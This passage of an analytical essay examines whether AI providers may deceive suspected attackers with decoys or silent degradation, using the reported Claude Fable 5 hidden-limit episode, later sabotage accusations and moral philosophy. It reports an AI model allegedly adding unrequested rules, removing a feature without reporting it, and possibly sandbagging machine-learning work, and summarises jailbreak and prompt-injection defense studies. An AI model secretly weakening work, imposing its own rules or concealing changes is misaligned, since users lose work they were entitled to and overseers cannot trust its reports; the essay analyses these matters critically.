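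Defenses for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model will read. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. When the attackers adapted to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defenses let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario.

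ProAct and HoneyTrap were not among the 12, but the result is a reason to doubt their figures. HoneyTrap's own "adaptive" test used prompts prepared in advance, a method that Nasr and colleagues criticize. A decoy might also have done little against these attackers, because the team checked its successful attacks by hand for scoring errors.

However, they wanted to learn whether a defense could be broken at all, and deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. The argument for decoys is that they make attacks take more time and resources. A defense that makes an attack take a week instead of an hour may deter many people and still count as broken in the study.

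*AgentShield* (2026) reports a better result for traps. It gives an AI agent fake tools and other bait that the agent should touch only if someone has hijacked it. The test consisted of 48 attacks designed to avoid detection, some by attackers who knew every detail of the defense, run 1,728 times on four models. None escaped detection on the two commercial models, but one of those models refused every attack, so this result rests on 43 successful attacks against the other, GPT-4o-mini. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped. The attackers also used a fixed list of attacks, whereas those in Nasr and colleagues' study kept searching for one that worked.

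### Secret and announced decoys

When the policy is secret, attackers don't check for decoys, so in the first example they lose 15 instead of 5. This advantage lasts only until attackers learn of the policy. Someone with two accounts could discover it by asking the same question from both.

Security researchers often assume that the attacker knows about the defense. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move before responding. Pawlick and colleagues describe one such game, by Durkota and colleagues, in which the attacker knows how many honeypots a network contains but not which machines they are. A language model provider could likewise announce that some answers are decoys without identifying them.

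In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) study a defender that chooses between two kinds of protection over several rounds and can tell the attacker the truth about its choice, say nothing, or lie. Two of them had earlier suggested that a defender with no other secrets should tell the truth if that is also the cheapest option. When the attacker is unsure how valuable or well protected a defender is, some defenders do better by lying. But if the attacker sees each round's real defenses before the next round, the lie works only once, because the attacker can compare it with those defenses and learn what kind of defender it faces.

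Telling attackers about decoys can make the decoys work better, as it seemed to in the Tularosa experiment. In a test of RedHerring, an agent warned about decoys found fewer holes even in programs without decoys, apparently because the warning made it suspicious of real holes.

A provider could even announce decoys and send none. Rowe and colleagues suggested that network defenders could get some of the benefit of decoys just by spreading stories about them. In their 46-week experiment, attacks on a honeypot declined as they made it more obvious, but they called the results inconclusive, partly because new machines attract more attacks at first. A chatbot provider that bluffed this way could keep every answer genuine, but honest users would still doubt those answers, and attackers who kept checking would eventually notice that they never found a fake.

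An announcement can limit the damage to honest users if the provider discloses where or how often it uses decoys. It could promise never to answer medical questions with decoys, or publish the share of harmless conversations that receive one. If that share were 0.5% and users believed it, few would need to change how they use the chatbot. But attackers would also learn from the medical promise that they could trust those answers, so the provider would have to rely on refusals there.

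A leak combines the drawbacks of keeping decoys secret and announcing them. Attackers start checking for decoys, as copiers could do after the Claude Code leak showed them the switch for fake tools. Honest users learn that the provider has been sending false answers but not how often, and they have little reason to believe any figure it then publishes. They may also blame decoys for the model's ordinary mistakes. A leak also casts doubt on answers people have already used, which an announcement made in advance would not do. The provider could search its logs and tell everyone who received a decoy, but that would mean telling the attackers too.

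## Silent degradation in products, and how users reacted

In June 2026 Anthropic itself disclosed a form of silent degradation, but it still faced the reaction that a leak might have caused.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. According to a paragraph on page 13, Fable 5 would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, but Anthropic would make the model's help less effective without telling the user.

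The paragraph, which Willison quoted the next day, gave three examples of the work Anthropic had in mind: software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic expected the hidden changes, such as steering vectors, to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

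That is only about 300 requests in a million, but they would have come from a few customers. If the affected organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be lower if they used Claude more than the average customer, as AI developers probably do.

In the system card, Anthropic explains that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit also works on developers who ignore the terms. It worried about speeding up other companies' work on systems as risky as its own but possibly with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. After the limit became controversial, Anthropic also cited national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson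 saying the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their chips.

### Whether the limit covered distillation

WinBuzzer (2026) wrote that Anthropic could secretly degrade its answers when it suspected distillation. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), also named distillation as a target.

Both are wrong. Anthropic's original system card contrasted the hidden limit with its "interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts", which users could see. Anthropic's launch announcement likewise promised that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would handle suspected distillation and that users would know. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the arrangement the same way. The confusion is understandable because a company building a rival model might both train it on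 Claude's answers and ask Claude to help write the training software. Anthropic hid only its response to the request for help.

Quiroz-Gutierrez made a different mistake, writing that Fable 5 would switch to a less capable model, which the original card ruled out. An older model makes the same mistakes it always made, and developers can look up how well it performs, but a strong model that its provider has altered for one request may fail in ways that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures. It discusses them as a possible welfare problem for the model and found that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress. Customers can't tell from that finding how often the launched version would have given a wrong answer.

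### What critics objected to

Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Someone whose request is refused can rephrase it, use another company's model or do the work without AI, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer has no reason to do any of these. A research team might test a promising training method with code from Fable 5, get poor results and abandon the method, even though the fault was in the code. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly.

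Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, suggested that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. The written policy was much narrower, but a medical researcher who got a bad answer about machine learning could not have found out whether the classifier had wrongly flagged the question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a similar worry about academic research.

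Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, and the limit applied to anyone who might build a competing model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading company should stop using its top model for that work and let everyone else have it.

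Howard's objection doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. A company would want to restrict its rivals and not itself whether it believed they were less careful or only wanted to beat them, so the restriction is poor evidence of either motive. Anthropic has since accepted a small limit on its own work. In November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

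Howard's complaint would have applied equally to an open refusal. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. We therefore can't tell from the backlash how much of the anger a notice would have prevented.

### The apology and the cost of a visible limit

On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible fallback for these requests, like the one it already had for cybersecurity and biology. On June 11, it rewrote the passage in the system card and noted the change at the front of the document.

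Willison (2026) also quotes a longer explanation from Anthropic's account for developers. Anthropic said it had hidden the limit partly to release Fable 5 quickly, since a visible safeguard takes longer to get right. It had also expected fewer false positives, as described earlier.

A notice that a classifier has flagged a request helps a developer find a wording that gets past it, just as refusals help people find jailbreaks. A visible classifier therefore has to flag many similar requests, including harmless ones, that a hidden classifier can ignore.

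This argument has two weaknesses. The companies Anthropic was most worried about are also among the best able to notice bad help, since they routinely measure how fast their training software runs and how good the resulting models are. They could also give the same task to two models, or to Claude through an unrelated account. A student with one account and no benchmark would find bad help much harder to notice.

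Also, only Anthropic could measure the low rate of false positives. The outside test described earlier relied on visible blocks to count the harmless exam questions that Fable 5 blocked. A hidden limit would have produced only some poor answers, which look like ordinary model mistakes. Anthropic would also have lost the complaints that help a company correct its classifier, because users can't report a safeguard they don't know has affected them.

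Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers, but didn't estimate how many more. The system card's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming tasks, show the drawback of a visible fallback more clearly. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the extra safeguards.

| Model | Score | Runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
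|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | Not applicable |

Once a run triggered a fallback, Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Safeguards interrupted about a fifth of the runs but lowered the overall score by less than four percentage points, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as the newer model at these tasks. On a task that only the newer model could do, the user would lose much more, but they would know why and could take the task elsewhere.

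A visible fallback also requires an older model that is weak enough to be safe and good enough to be useful. Anthropic could openly route dangerous cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 because, as Axios reports, that model lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. Fallback models will probably improve as newer models replace them, so a provider may have to choose an older one or refuse such requests outright.

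### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem four months before Fable 5. Starting in February 2026, if a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, its newest programming model, looked like a cyberattack, OpenAI rerouted it to the older GPT-5.2. At first it did not notify users. A fault also made the system flag too many requests, so some programmers doing harmless work got a weaker model than the one they had chosen. OpenAI later added notifications.

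The rerouted users were better off in one respect than those whom Anthropic's hidden limit would have affected. GPT-5.2 was not deliberately impaired, whereas Anthropic planned to impair the model that did the work. The two can still look much alike to users, since each produces a disappointing answer under the name of a better model.

The fault also shows that notices can help expose errors, a practical benefit that has little to do with honesty. If every rerouted programmer had seen a notice, a sudden rise in false positives would have led to many complaints about rerouting. Without notices, users could complain only that the model seemed worse, which people often say about language models for other reasons.

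### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On November 24, the developer Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote that Claude would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used it for machine-learning research. He had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to models from OpenAI or Google. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), his claim received nearly 3 million views.

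Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse, who trains models to draw pixel art, compared images from two of his models. The one he had built with Google's Gemini Neon produced better images after 4,000 training steps than the one he had built with Claude's help did after 24,000. He then asked Gemini Neon to audit his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes made one of his systems generate output 1.6 times faster.

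According to Huxiu, an audit of the image-training code found that Claude had frozen the part of the model that handles text, against an explicit instruction. Claude had also failed to store the numerical representations of the captions, so the program recalculated them at every step. It had also made one part of the training calculation run four to six times per step.

These are serious faults if the audit was right, but they don't show intent. Recalculating the captions wastes time without making the images worse, and programmers make this kind of mistake too. The comparison involved one developer and one pair of models, with no repeated runs, so it can't show whether Claude makes more such mistakes in machine learning than in other work. Gemini Neon's review also wasn't blind, unless Astropulse hid which model had written the code. A better test would give several models the same tasks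 many times, include equally hard tasks unrelated to AI, and have reviewers judge the code without knowing which model wrote it.

Several people offered Claude's own admissions as proof. Schirano said that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but not explain it. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, replied that questioning a model this way proves nothing, because after a long and frustrating conversation it will almost always apologize, even for a correct decision.

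One complaint wasn't about building rival models. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had spoiled a system for estimating IQ. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes the records Kozloski posted. If they are accurate, Claude agreed to add the feature, later removed it under its own rule, and didn't report the removal. The records are better evidence of a concealed change than slow code is, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic ordered one.

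### An experiment that shrank

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, tried to test the suspicion directly. He had Claude Code write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In one condition, he told it that the code would train a new model and that no human would review it. At first he reported that this made Claude Code take 42% longer and produce 25% fewer kernels that ran faster than PyTorch, a standard software library.

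Other researchers pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. He then ran a larger version of the experiment with 36 tasks, and the difference in quality fell to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code also wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands in the unreviewed condition, so it wasn't doing less work.

The new result, which Anthropic shared, weakens the claim that Claude does worse work when it believes nobody will check. But with only 36 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also couldn't have detected a limit like the one from June, which depended on the subject of the request. Claude Code was writing kernels whether or not Du mentioned a new model, so a limit on kernel work would probably have worsened the results in both groups and left no difference between them.

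### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, answered Schirano the next day and published a longer statement on November 27. He said Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and did not degrade its answers about AI research while serving them. He acknowledged that Anthropic had degraded such answers for two days in June and called that a mistake.

Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He said this also happened outside machine learning and in Anthropic's own internal work, and he advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and delete them. Overcaution fits Kozloski's account fairly well. It doesn't explain why a program would calculate the same captions thousands of times, but Arbus also said Claude sometimes makes ordinary mistakes.

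Anthropic had, however, limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including kernel work, so that it was roughly as capable in those areas as the less powerful Opus 5.5. According to Huxiu, Anthropic disclosed this in the model's announcement. By November, a customer who asked Claude for help with AI development might have encountered any of three arrangements, depending on the model and the date.

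| Arrangement | Who gets weaker help | What the user sees at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on Fable 5, June 9 until Anthropic replaced it | People whose requests the system flags | Nothing |
| Visible fallback, on Fable 5 and later on Opus 5.5 | People whose requests the system flags | A notice, or a reason for the refusal |
| Limit in training, on Fable 5.2 | Everyone who asks for that kind of help | Nothing |

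Limiting a skill in training avoids false positives, because there is no detector and Anthropic doesn't treat any user as a suspect. But it also means users aren't notified when they run into the limit. Someone who hasn't read the announcement may be surprised when an otherwise excellent model writes mediocre kernels, and could reasonably wonder whether this is deliberate. In a sense it is, although Anthropic has publicly disclosed the limit and the model isn't adding faults to the code.

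### Whether June made November worse

In September, Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 system card that its safeguards would not covertly alter the model's responses. On its support page, it promised a notice for every fallback. Wright reports that some users believed Anthropic had broken the promise, and one began his complaint with "once again". People also shared screenshots of the original Fable 5 system card as if it were still in force.

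A user who sees bad code has to judge whether it is sabotage or ordinary error, and that judgment depends partly on how likely sabotage seemed beforehand, which a company's history affects. Before June, most users would have had little reason to consider sabotage. Afterward, they knew that Anthropic could weaken answers about AI development, had thought this justified, and had at one point done it. This history makes bad code from Anthropic's model more suspicious than identical code from another company's only by changing how likely sabotage seemed beforehand, but that matters a lot when the evidence is as ambiguous as slow training code.

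Anthropic also had trouble producing evidence in its own favor. A visible fallback leaves a notice, but a user would see no notice if the company were honest or if it were hiding a limit. Users can't tell the difference from their own conversations, so they have to rely on the word of the company they doubt. An outside auditor with access to the servers could check whether anything altered the requests. A more modest step would be to run large, repeated tests like the ones Du attempted.

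However, Anthropic itself disclosed the June limit on the day it released the model. Users who cite the old system card as proof of bad faith rarely give the company credit for publishing it. A company willing to admit to a hidden limit then might be expected to admit to one now, particularly after promising in writing that it had none.

The complaints might also have spread without the June episode. Goldman mentions an earlier wave of complaints in 2026, after Anthropic quietly made changes to Claude Code that developers said had made it perform worse. Users of many AI products suspect a secret downgrade when results disappoint them. The accusers cited June as a precedent, but nobody can observe whether the same posts would have spread as widely if they had been about a company with no such history.

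### Experiments on trust

The three episodes are also limited as evidence about users in general. The people who complained were mostly AI researchers and programmers, who know how these systems work and have large audiences. Views and angry posts don't show how many customers left, or whether those who stayed began to check their answers. The episodes also don't include any silent degradation that users never discovered. Controlled experiments can isolate some of these effects, but those described here tested different kinds of deception and error.

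Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow published an experiment in 2006 that compared how trust recovers after bad treatment with and without deception. Participants repeatedly decided whether to pass money to a partner, which increased its value, and the partner could return some or keep it all. When the partner kept the money for a while and then behaved well, trust could recover. When the partner had also made deceptive promises, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a new promise and a run of fair behavior. The participants were playing with strangers, and a customer who depends on a particular model may forgive more, or at least keep paying. Anthropic's case was also milder because it had published its policy, though most of its customers would not have read as far as page 13.

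Silent degradation could reduce trust even if nobody discovered it, because users would still see the extra mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which people chose between relying on an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Flagged users, most of them innocent if attackers are rare, might simply conclude that a secretly weakened model was bad.

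Confident mistakes seem to be especially harmful. In a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people played a game in which they bet on whether an AI system's answers were right after seeing how confident it was. A few answers with misleading confidence were enough to lower people's trust and their results in the game, and both recovered slowly. A hidden limit that weakens a model's answers without changing its assured tone would produce errors of this kind.

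Some evidence suggests that an explanation helps. In Kizilcec's 2016 experiment, classmates graded the work of 103 students, and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless the grade came with an explanation of how the adjustment worked. Adding the raw grades and further detail undid the benefit. This is consistent with giving users a short notice, as a visible fallback does, though getting a disappointing grade is different from losing access to the best model.

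Disclosure has drawbacks too. In 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann published in 2025, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI in their work, even when the person volunteered the information. Trust fell further when someone else exposed it. The experiments were about people's own use of AI, not hidden limits on a product, but a provider faces a similar choice. A notice will irritate some customers every time it appears, while a hidden limit does the provider no harm until someone discovers it.

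## Whether a model may deceive a suspected attacker

A hidden measure may still wrong the people it affects even if nobody discovers it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that bear on whether a model may deceive a suspected attacker, and philosophers have argued about a similar question for more than two centuries.

### The companies' own rules

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* is a commentary on the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. It quotes a passage on what Claude should do when it gives only some of the help a person wants. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back, rather than "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a weaker answer while implying that it is the best the model can do. Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it should be open that it isn't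 helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

This allows some secrecy. Claude can refuse to help the thief get past two-factor authentication without revealing which part of the request looked suspicious. It can also answer the harmless half of a question if it makes clear that it has left something out. But it can't send a decoy, and the passage makes no exception for people Claude suspects.

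Anthropic treats some false statements as harmless. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi, mentions Anthropic's category of "performative assertions", in which a speaker explicitly plays devil's advocate or another character. A decoy would fit this category only if the recipient knew it was a performance, and then it wouldn't deceive anyone. Zvi also quotes Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude to be honest, including that honesty is central to human ethics and that Claude's position and influence on society raise the stakes.

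Even a refusal can be dishonest. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* begins with a parent who decides a small child has had enough raisins and falsely says there are none left. Claude models, the article says, sometimes do something similar by claiming to be unable to do something they are unwilling to do. A chatbot would be doing the same thing if it told the locked-out account owner that it knew nothing about account recovery.

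OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories, where they must refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. Neither is a decoy, although a user could mistake a partial answer for a full one if the model didn't say it had left something out. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29.

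In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behavior, and Anthropic's constitution is likewise about Claude's behavior. Their rules about what a model may write therefore don't settle what a company may do to the reply afterward.

### The attacker's claim to the truth

One argument for decoys is that attackers have given up any claim to an honest answer. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued this way in 1797 about a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is hunting, is in your house. Constant held that every duty corresponds to someone's right and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so you have no duty to tell the murderer the truth.

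Immanuel Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He agreed that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force you to speak. But he thought it would wrong people in general, because lies make all statements less credible and weaken the contracts that depend on them. He also held liars responsible for whatever follows. If your friend has slipped out without your knowledge, and the murderer leaves because of your lie and finds him, you share the blame for his death.

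Many readers have found this conclusion horrifying, but Kant was discussing cases in which a person can't avoid answering yes or no. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) explains that the murderer also threatens to kill the householder, which rules out silence. A chatbot, however, can always refuse to answer. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Korsgaard quotes earlier lectures in which Kant accepted a lie as "a weapon of defense", but only for someone who could not save himself by staying silent. The example of the murderer at the door therefore supports decoys less than it first appears to.

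A refusal can sometimes give away the answer. If a murderer asked where your friend was and you refused to say, he would probably guess. If a chatbot refused to confirm a step in a dangerous procedure only when the user had guessed it correctly, the refusal would confirm the guess. The provider could avoid this by having the chatbot refuse to comment on any guess, right or wrong. A refusal would still reveal that an automated jailbreak's prompt had failed, but not what the answer would have been.

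Korsgaard gives a more careful defense of lying to the murderer. One of Kant's tests is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation did it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. Lying to the murderer passes if he has hidden his purpose. He assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he will believe you even if everyone who recognizes a murderer lies. By deceiving you, he has put himself in what Korsgaard calls "a morally unprotected position".

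Applied to chatbots, this would oddly allow a provider to lie to an attacker who poses as a novelist, but not to one who openly asks for help with a murder. Korsgaard accepts this result in the original case, writing that if the murderer announces his purpose, you can only refuse to answer, unless he forces you to. One objection, published by Cambridge University Press, is that if we may lie to a devious murderer, we should be able to lie to an honest one too.

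Korsgaard's argument also doesn't justify lying to a real novelist, who hasn't deceived anyone. A provider that relied on it would have to detect dishonesty, but most of the detectors described earlier flag dangerous subjects or suspicious wording. And the argument assumes that the attacker doesn't expect to be suspected, whereas people who write jailbreaks usually do.

The argument applies even if the deceiver's purpose isn't bad. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey to find suitable people to give money to. If you saw through this, her argument would permit you to lie to him to get some of the money, but you would have no good reason to. She thinks it would be better to tell him that you know what he is doing. A safety researcher who tests a chatbot with a false cover story is in much the same position as the philanthropist, and a chatbot that openly refuses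 is doing the equivalent of telling him that you know.

### Preventing serious harm

Decoys might also be justified by the harm they prevent. If someone planning to release a pathogen spent months on a false procedure, the delay could save many lives. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard describes the consequentialist view that lying is wrong because of its harmful effects. On that view, a large enough benefit could justify deceiving some innocent people.

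In the earlier example, a detector flagged 95 malicious conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Sending decoys to everyone flagged would be better than refusing them all if the average extra benefit per attacker were more than about 53 times the average extra harm per innocent user (5,000 / 95). A decoy with even a small chance of preventing a pandemic could meet this standard, but one that wasted an hour of an account thief's time probably would not.

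The benefit of a decoy over a refusal is the additional harm it prevents. That depends on how likely the attacker is to believe the decoy and stop searching elsewhere. We can't infer from the experiments with ProAct and HoneyTrap how often a person with a serious plan would do so.

Korsgaard allows for extreme cases without weighing consequences every time. She treats complete honesty as an ideal for ordinary life, which people may depart from when following it would make them "a tool of evil". Even then, the ideal should help them choose the least objectionable option. She mentions Cardinal Newman's answer to the murderer problem, which was to knock the man down and call the police. Kant thought lying was worse than using force, because it interferes so directly with another person's reasoning.

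A provider's equivalent of Newman's answer is to suspend the account and, in a serious case, report the person. A mistaken suspension or report can do more damage than a decoy, but the user knows about it and can object. Korsgaard's defense of lying in evil circumstances therefore supports decoys only where refusing, suspending and reporting would not be enough.

### The comparison with undercover work

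Supporters of decoys can point out that many people accept deception by undercover police. *When Doing Wrong Means Doing Right* considers a less familiar case, in which police mislead journalists during an investigation, and accepts it only under strict conditions, including a serious offense, no alternative means and a formal review by senior officials beforehand. The police should deceive as little as possible, and only passively, by letting reporters draw the wrong conclusion from a staged event instead of lying to them directly.

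A provider trying to stop a biological attack would meet the first condition, but most decoy systems would not easily meet the others. The model can usually refuse instead, and nobody reviews a decoy before ProAct sends it. HoneyTrap's misdirection is also active deception. A fake model server or a planted password is closer to passive deception, since the intruder draws the wrong conclusion without being given a false answer.

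Police deception can also cause harm that its supporters may overlook. The Cato Institute's *Broken Trust* links police lies during interrogations to false confessions, a leading cause of wrongful convictions in the United States. It also argues that officers who learn to deceive suspects may start to lie in police reports and court testimony. A company could face a similar problem if its staff got used to altering answers whenever a customer looked troublesome.

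### Suspicion, scale and recourse

Unlike the householder in Kant's example, who knows who is at the door, a chatbot provider has only a detector's estimate of whether a user is an attacker. If attackers are rare, most of the people the detector flags will be innocent. Every safeguard, including refusal, relies on suspicion, as defenders of decoys can point out. But a mistaken decoy can do more harm than a mistaken refusal, so a provider should need stronger evidence to send a decoy.

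Scale is another difference. The neighbors can still trust a person who once lied to a murderer, because they have no reason to think they will ever be in the murderer's position. A provider applies its exception automatically to everyone who resembles an attacker, and its users can't be sure that they don't. However, a provider can control a policy better than a frightened householder can control an improvised lie. It can restrict decoys to a few subjects, measure how often they reach innocent users and let outsiders check the results, though these safeguards only help if the provider uses them.

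Recourse is harder to provide because someone who believes a decoy has no reason to appeal. The provider could tell innocent users afterward that they had been deceived, but it would first have to work out which users were innocent, and by then it might be too late for a parent who had asked about a poison.

### Bok's publicity test

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a way to decide whether a particular lie is justified, which Fullinwider summarizes in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying, because everyone benefits from a society where people mostly tell the truth, and a liar takes advantage of this without contributing to it.

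To overcome the presumption against lying, a person should first look for truthful alternatives. They should then consider their relationship with the person they want to deceive, the good and harm the lie would do, and its effect on truthfulness in general. Finally, they should ask whether a reasonable public would accept their reasons. Bok advises consulting people with different outlooks, because liars justify their own lies too easily and the people they deceive almost never accept the justification.

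Before adopting a policy of deceiving suspected attackers, a company could publish a draft and ask doctors, novelists, security testers and ordinary customers for their views. They would probably reject a policy of sending false answers to everyone the company's software flagged, because the model could refuse without lying and most of the recipients would be innocent. They would be more likely to accept a policy that allowed decoys only in response to requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, required human review before each decoy, and kept the content of every decoy harmless.

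The test requires the provider to defend the policy openly, but not to reveal each decoy. Korsgaard similarly thinks a householder could announce in advance that she would say whatever was necessary to hide the truth from murderers. The murderer would then know she was "not going to be a reliable source of information" and would look elsewhere. The householder loses nothing by this, but a chatbot provider sells reliable information, so a similar announcement might drive away honest customers as well as attackers. The reaction to Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 suggests that some honest customers would object strongly.

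One of Bok's examples resembles a bait question. A headhunter checked job candidates by inventing a rumor, such as that a candidate didn't get along with her colleagues, and seeing how the person giving the reference responded. She was proud of this method, but Fullinwider suggests that she might have thought differently if she had imagined another headhunter telling her own boss such a rumor about her. Her boss might deny it and still hesitate to promote her. A bait question can do similar damage if it leaves a record of apparent interest in crime on an innocent user's account.

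### Lying, misleading, withholding and tagging

Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. People can also deceive without lying. In Fullinwider's example, a patient asks about test results, and the doctor cheerfully and truthfully says they will be available tomorrow, despite already having early signs that they are bad. HoneyTrap's vague replies also deceive without lying when they contain nothing false but make an attacker feel close to success.

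A chatbot can withhold information without deceiving anyone. When it refuses to answer, the user knows that it has withheld an answer. If it pretends that an incomplete answer is complete, it misleads the user. A hidden tag leaves the content true, but the user doesn't know that the text is tagged, which might matter to someone who wants to publish it anonymously.

Korsgaard argues that an action treats someone merely as a means if it depends on the person's ignorance or powerlessness. We can therefore separate these cases by asking whether each measure would still work if the user knew about it and could refuse it.

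| Measure | What the provider hides | Would it still do its job if the user knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Perhaps its reasons | Yes |
| Open request for proof of authorization | Nothing | Yes |
| Watermark on all replies | How to detect the mark | Usually, unless the user rewrites the text |
| Bait question | That the question is a test | Only against careless attackers |
| Silent degradation | That a better answer was available | No, because the user would go elsewhere |
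| Decoy answer | That the answer is false | No |

This question is about whether people know that the measure applies to a particular reply. The experiments with RedHerring suggest that a decoy policy may still work if attackers know that some replies are false but not which ones. But neither the attacker nor an innocent user has agreed to any particular lie.

Korsgaard argues that agreeing to remain uninformed differs from agreeing to be deceived. A patient can ask a doctor not to mention a fatal illness, but if the patient agreed that the doctor could lie about anything, it would make little sense to trust the doctor afterward. Korsgaard is answering an objection similar to one a provider might raise, that users agreed to decoys when they accepted its terms of service. On this view, the terms can permit the provider to withhold answers, but a false answer would still be dishonest.

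### Whether it matters who deceives

A provider can send the same false answer by instructing its main model to lie, having a separate model write the decoy, or altering a genuine reply before the user sees it. An operator (a company that builds a product on the model) can also change replies on its own servers without the provider knowing.

These arrangements make no difference to the locked-out owner, who asked the assistant for help and got a false procedure under its name. They also do not change who is responsible. In Korsgaard's reading of Kant, liars take over part of a decision that an honest person would leave to others, and so become responsible for the results. Here the company decided to deceive its users, so it is responsible even if several programs carried out the deception.

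The arrangement does affect whether the model breaks its own rules. If Claude refused a request and another program replaced the refusal with a decoy, Claude would have behaved as Anthropic's constitution requires, but the user would still have been misled. The hidden limit on Fable 5 would also have misled users without necessarily making the model break its rules. A model that Anthropic had weakened from outside might sincerely do its best, so it would not be sandbagging, but Anthropic would be passing off weaker work as the model's full effort. Anthropic's later promise not to alter Opus 5.5's responses covertly rules out both practices for that model, because it covers the safeguards as well as the model itself.

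A practical advantage of using a separate decoy writer is that the main model doesn't have to learn to deceive. But keeping the two apart may be difficult in a long conversation. If the user asks a follow-up question about the decoy, the main model sees the decoy in the conversation as if it had written it. Correcting the errors would expose the decoy and might even give the user the real answer, while explaining the false steps further would make the main model part of the deception. The decoy writer could take over the rest of the conversation, but then a wrongly suspected user would get no more honest answers.

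### Whether false answers spread to other behavior

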